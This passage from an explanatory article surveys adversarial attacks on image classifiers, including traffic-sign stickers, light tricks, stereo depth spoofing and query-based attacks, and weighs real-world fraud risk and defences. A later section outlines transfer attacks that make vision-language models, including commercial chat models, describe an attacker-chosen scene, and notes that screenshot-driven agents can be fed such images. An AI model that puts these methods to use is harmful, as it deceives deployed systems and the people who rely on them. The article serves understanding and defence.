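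Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. The only car that was fooled had a memory, and all six attacks on the car without one failed, probably because they did not transfer to its detector.

A newer experiment fits the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a text-to-image generator to design patterns that cars would mistake for signs. Two commercial vehicles displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. An accurate copy of a real sign would presumably fool both cars and people, so the attack shows a difference between them only to the extent that people do not read the pattern as a sign.

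### Light, patches on people and the rest of the car

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe several attacks that need no stickers on the sign, or none that show by day:

- A round mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to read it as 80 km/h.
- Patches made of reflective material become active only when a car's headlights shine on them at night.
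- GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs to put coloured stripes on a sign in the camera's image, although people see nothing unusual.

GhostStripe works because many cameras record a picture line by line, so a quickly flickering light makes some lines bright and others dark. The human eye blends the flicker, but a person shown the recorded image would see the stripes. The difference between person and machine begins in the camera, before the network receives anything, so this attack is poor evidence that networks recognise objects differently from the brain.

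Other attacks hide people from object detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone to film a pedestrian from a moving car. A research detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when they had a blank sheet of paper on their chest, but missed them when the sheet carried a printed adversarial patch.

A missed detection does not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. An attack's success rate against a detector alone is therefore a poor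 guide to its danger.

### Stripes that make an object look nearer or farther

Some physical attacks change the distance a machine measures instead of the label it gives. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras side by side. A point on an object appears in a slightly different place in each image, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that its distance is inversely proportional to this shift, called the disparity:

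distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a disparity of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. To find the disparity, the program looks for the patch in one image that best matches a patch in the other. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the patch matches almost equally well at disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. The program may then choose the wrong one.

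The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system estimated that part of it was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The university's account gives no success rates.

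A small, well-placed pattern can reportedly be enough to fool a vision system, but its design seems to matter. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect. The system estimated the distance as 7.1 metres instead of the true 7. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated elements made the patch much more effective.

Conventional algorithms make the same mistake, so the cause is the ambiguity of the pattern rather than a flaw specific to neural networks. People can also misjudge the distance of a repeating wallpaper pattern when their two eyes line up on different repeats. An ordinary fence may have the same effect, even without an attacker. Rampazzi's team changed the conventional algorithms to detect repeated patterns and avoid choosing a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences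 in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### Whether anyone has been harmed

None of these studies reports an adversarial sign, patch or projection harming anyone outside research. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian, but they do not describe either as an attack.

There are no known cases, but some may have gone unrecognized, because investigators could easily mistake adversarial stickers for graffiti, and a projected pattern leaves no trace. However, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also cover it or take it down, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers as well.

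## What the attacks mean for systems in use

People can fool many other image classifiers with methods as crude as covering a stop sign. The danger to a particular system depends on what an attacker can change, what they can learn about the classifier, how many tries they get and how much they would gain from a wrong label.

### What an attacker needs

| What the attacker can reach | Attacks this allows | A simpler trick |
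|---|---|---|
| Image file and the classifier's weights | Gradient attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD) | Submit a different image |
| Image file and probabilities, over many queries | One-pixel attack, Square Attack | Submit a different image |
| Image file and final label, over many queries | Decision-based attacks | Crop or blur the image until it gets through |
| Image file only | Transfer from a substitute network | Crop or blur it and hope |
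| An object in front of the camera | Patches and stickers | Cover the object or wear a disguise |

A service that returns only a label blocks the one-pixel attack in its original form, but not decision-based attacks. Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They start from a photograph of a cat and move it towards the dog in small random steps, undoing any step that changes the label. The final image looks like the dog but still lies just inside the region that the classifier labels "cat".

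Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The original one-pixel attack used 12,400 to 20,000 queries on small photographs. If a service limits each account to 100 images a day, 1,000 queries take ten days with one account, or one day with ten.

Experiments often assume that the attacker has extensive access to the classifier. Korpihalkola and colleagues ran their searches on a packaged copy of the cancer detector for up to five days. A hospital might notice someone running such searches on its own system.

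### Medical scans and insurance payments

*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) proposes checking for a motive to attack by asking whether the person who sends in the data wants a different result from the person who runs the algorithm. Often there is no such conflict. Someone whose phone sorts holiday photographs, for example, has no reason to fool it. In American medicine there can be a conflict, because a clinic supplies the scan and an insurer pays the bill.

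Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, warned in the journal *Science* that this conflict could make medical systems a target. Suppose an insurer must pay for an eye operation whenever a scan meets a set criterion. A clinic could then earn money by nudging borderline scans over the line. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a later review, summarises the group's technical reasons for concern:

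- Experts often disagree about borderline scans, so a wrong label on one of them may not look suspicious.
- Hospitals take scans in a standard way, so an attack does not have to survive changes of angle or lighting as a road sign must.
- Many medical classifiers share the same basic design, which makes transfer easier.

*Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites an estimate that fraud took 3% of US health spending in 2019, or more than $100 billion. The paper also describes upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the patient received. This is much easier than altering the pixels of a scan. A dishonest clinic could also send in another patient's scan. Altering pixels becomes attractive only if the insurer's software compares scans with claims and other checks catch these simpler kinds of fraud.

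There is little evidence of actual attacks. In 2019, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. In 2023, *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* still presented insurance fraud with altered lung scans as a risk, but described no actual case.

### Evading filters and face checks

People try to evade image classifiers in use, but mostly without the methods that researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake web pages built to steal passwords. The detector combines several models that examine an image of the page and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, researchers found 100 adversarial images. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the picture without computing gradients.

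That sample may miss the most skilled attackers. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a well-made perturbation would produce a wrong label with high confidence, so the page would never reach an analyst.

Attackers have more to gain from fooling face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, or used deepfakes, photographs or videos of someone else, to claim unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud. He evidently did not need an adversarial attack such as the patterned spectacle frames researchers have printed, which make a face recognition system miss the wearer or take them for another person.

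The 80,000 attempts are only the ones the company caught, so the figure does not show how many succeeded. These cases also provide little evidence about how networks process faces, since a good mask or deepfake might fool a human clerk too.

### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. Like image classifiers, it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because it first turns the picture into numbers with an image encoder, often one similar to CLIP's.

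NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from January 2026, illustrates this with PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers gave it a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. They had the model's weights, so they could run PGD on the difference between the scores for the two words. After four steps, "stop" still led by 1.3 points. After eight steps, "go" led by 4.2 points, and after 20 steps it led by 8.1, which is odds of about 3,400 to 1.

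The same search could produce the answer "eject", which a traffic-light classifier with two labels could never give and a developer might not have planned for. Software that accepts only "stop" and "go" would block "eject" but still let the false "go" through.

NVIDIA also tried confining the changes to a white square, to imitate a sticker, and found the result too fragile to work in the physical world without training on simulated views. Attacks on a screen are easier because no printer or camera distorts the pattern. Some AI agents operate a computer using screenshots, so an attacker who buys a banner advertisement controls part of the image such an agent receives.

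**Commercial models.** Developers of commercial models keep the weights secret, so attackers rely on transfer. The usual method takes these steps:

1. Choose a source picture and a target picture that shows what the model should report instead.
2. Run both through several open image encoders, such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2.
3. Adjust the source picture, within an L∞ budget, until the encoders represent it much like the target.
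4. Submit the result to the commercial model and ask for a description.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, added a way to choose which parts of the picture to alter most. They cover parts of the picture, see how a chat model's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts that affect it most. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack's best success rate was 93% when the image was made without querying the model under attack, and 97% when some queries were used. Success meant that the model described the scene the attacker chose instead of the real one. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

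The researchers give the size of the changes as a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels. In the more familiar units, that is a typical change of less than about 8 steps out of 255, since

20 · log₁₀(255/8) ≈ 30.

Models differ in how easily such images fool them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one comparison, the attack succeeded on 85% of images against GPT-4o and 76% against Gemini 2.0, but far less often against Claude 3.5. The encoders used in the search may have resembled Claude's less than the other models', so the gap is weak evidence that Claude was harder to fool in general.

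Ordinary image processing may not help much against these attacks. Attackers can resize and crop the picture at random during the search so that the perturbation survives the company's processing of uploads. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its images still worked after such processing and after attempts to remove the perturbation. Computation is a bigger obstacle for attackers. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) notes that these attacks take hundreds of steps, each running through several encoders. The same paper also lists benign uses, such as protecting photographs of faces and making CAPTCHAs harder for software to solve.

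### Mistakes that nobody caused

Vision-language models also misread pictures that nobody has altered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

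The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The questions were also harder for models than a random sample, because Kelly's team started only from questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong.

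Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, errors in perception caused 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July, the best of six models solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles (10.6%), such as counting separate regions, while three people averaged 96.1%.

None of these errors involved an attacker. An operator can estimate the rate of such errors by checking a random sample of the system's work. That method doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker does not choose images at random. Even 10,000 correct answers on normal photographs are almost no evidence that the system will classify the next perturbed one correctly.

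Defending a network against attacks can make it less accurate on normal images. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks on these images by about 8.5 percentage points. That is a large loss for a system that nobody wants to fool, because the attack it guards against may never happen.

### Whether a different way of seeing is unsafe

The fact that a network sees differently from us is not enough reason to avoid relying on it, though many people draw that conclusion. Shops rely on barcode scanners, even though a scanner identifies a tin of soup in a completely different way from a shopper. Misreadings are rare, and a check digit exposes most of them. The scanner's main weakness is that a thief can stick the barcode of a cheap product on an expensive one.

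A classifier that works in an unfamiliar way may be acceptable if its errors are rare, if they can be detected, and if nobody can trigger them for gain. Adversarial attacks threaten all three conditions. Suppose a filter lets through one forbidden image in 1,000, and people upload 10,000 forbidden images a day. About 10 get through. If 1% of the uploads carry a perturbation that works 90% of the time, another 90 get through, so the number of errors rises about tenfold although the filter has not changed. The filter may also classify those 90 with high confidence, which makes the errors hard to detect.

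A system that saw the way people do would still not be safe, because masks and forged documents fool people. Differences between the system and a human reviewer can even be useful. If each misses 1% of bad images and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 bad image in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 if they always make the same mistakes.

### What operators can do

Limiting access is probably the cheapest measure. An operator can hide probabilities, cap the number of queries and watch for accounts that submit many near-identical pictures. A scanner can add a digital signature to each file so that later changes can be detected. Signatures would not stop a clinic from altering a scan before signing it, and query limits do not stop an attack that was developed on another network and also works on this one.

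Testers should use adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence, because many defences survived standard attacks and then failed. They also need to attack the version in use, because developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to make it run faster. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses.

**Rejecting unfamiliar inputs** works well against images that nobody designed to pass the check, but it has often failed against attackers who know about it. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and later work found that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly. A detector caught every image from Borji's attack on CIFAR-10 at first, but caught none once the attack's search took the detector into account.

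False alarms also add work for staff. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of normal images, the rate Borji used, and a system receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them attacks. Even if the detector catches all ten, staff have to look through about 510 flagged images to find them.

A second source of information helps if the attacker cannot corrupt both sources. If one attack fools a camera half the time and a separate attack independently fools a radar half the time, both sensors fail together in a quarter of attempts. If one pattern fools both, the second sensor gives no protection. Vassilev and colleagues report mixed evidence on models that combine several kinds of input. Some resisted attacks better, but others failed when researchers attacked every input at once. Information from outside the picture, such as a map of known stop signs or a patient's earlier test results, may be harder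 to fake.

Using a second network to check the first is less reliable than it seems, because both may make the same mistake. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Transfer attacks exploit similar shared weaknesses, so an image made to fool one network can also fool another.

**Human review** can help because most perturbed images do not mislead people. A pathologist who looked at the patch with a bright yellow pixel would still see the dividing cell. But choosing what to review is difficult. The phishing detector sent its analysts only low-confidence cases, and a successful attack often produces a high-confidence answer. Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence answers as well would catch some of these attacks, though a 2% sample would catch only one in 50. Review also works less well for borderline scans,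 where experts disagree even about the original.

### What NIST and EU law ask for

In NIST's voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, as the three defences that have held up. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing time, and formal verification does not yet scale to large networks. Widely used learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has. The researchers still consider testing worthwhile because it can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. They add that organisations may need other measures where the stakes are high.

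Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so providers have to judge what is appropriate to the risk.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates, according to the trade association Leaseurope, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The second group would include many medical devices, but cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules. The Act's list of stand-alone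 systems covers software that identifies people at a distance, but not checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, the kind that people tried to fool with masks and wigs.
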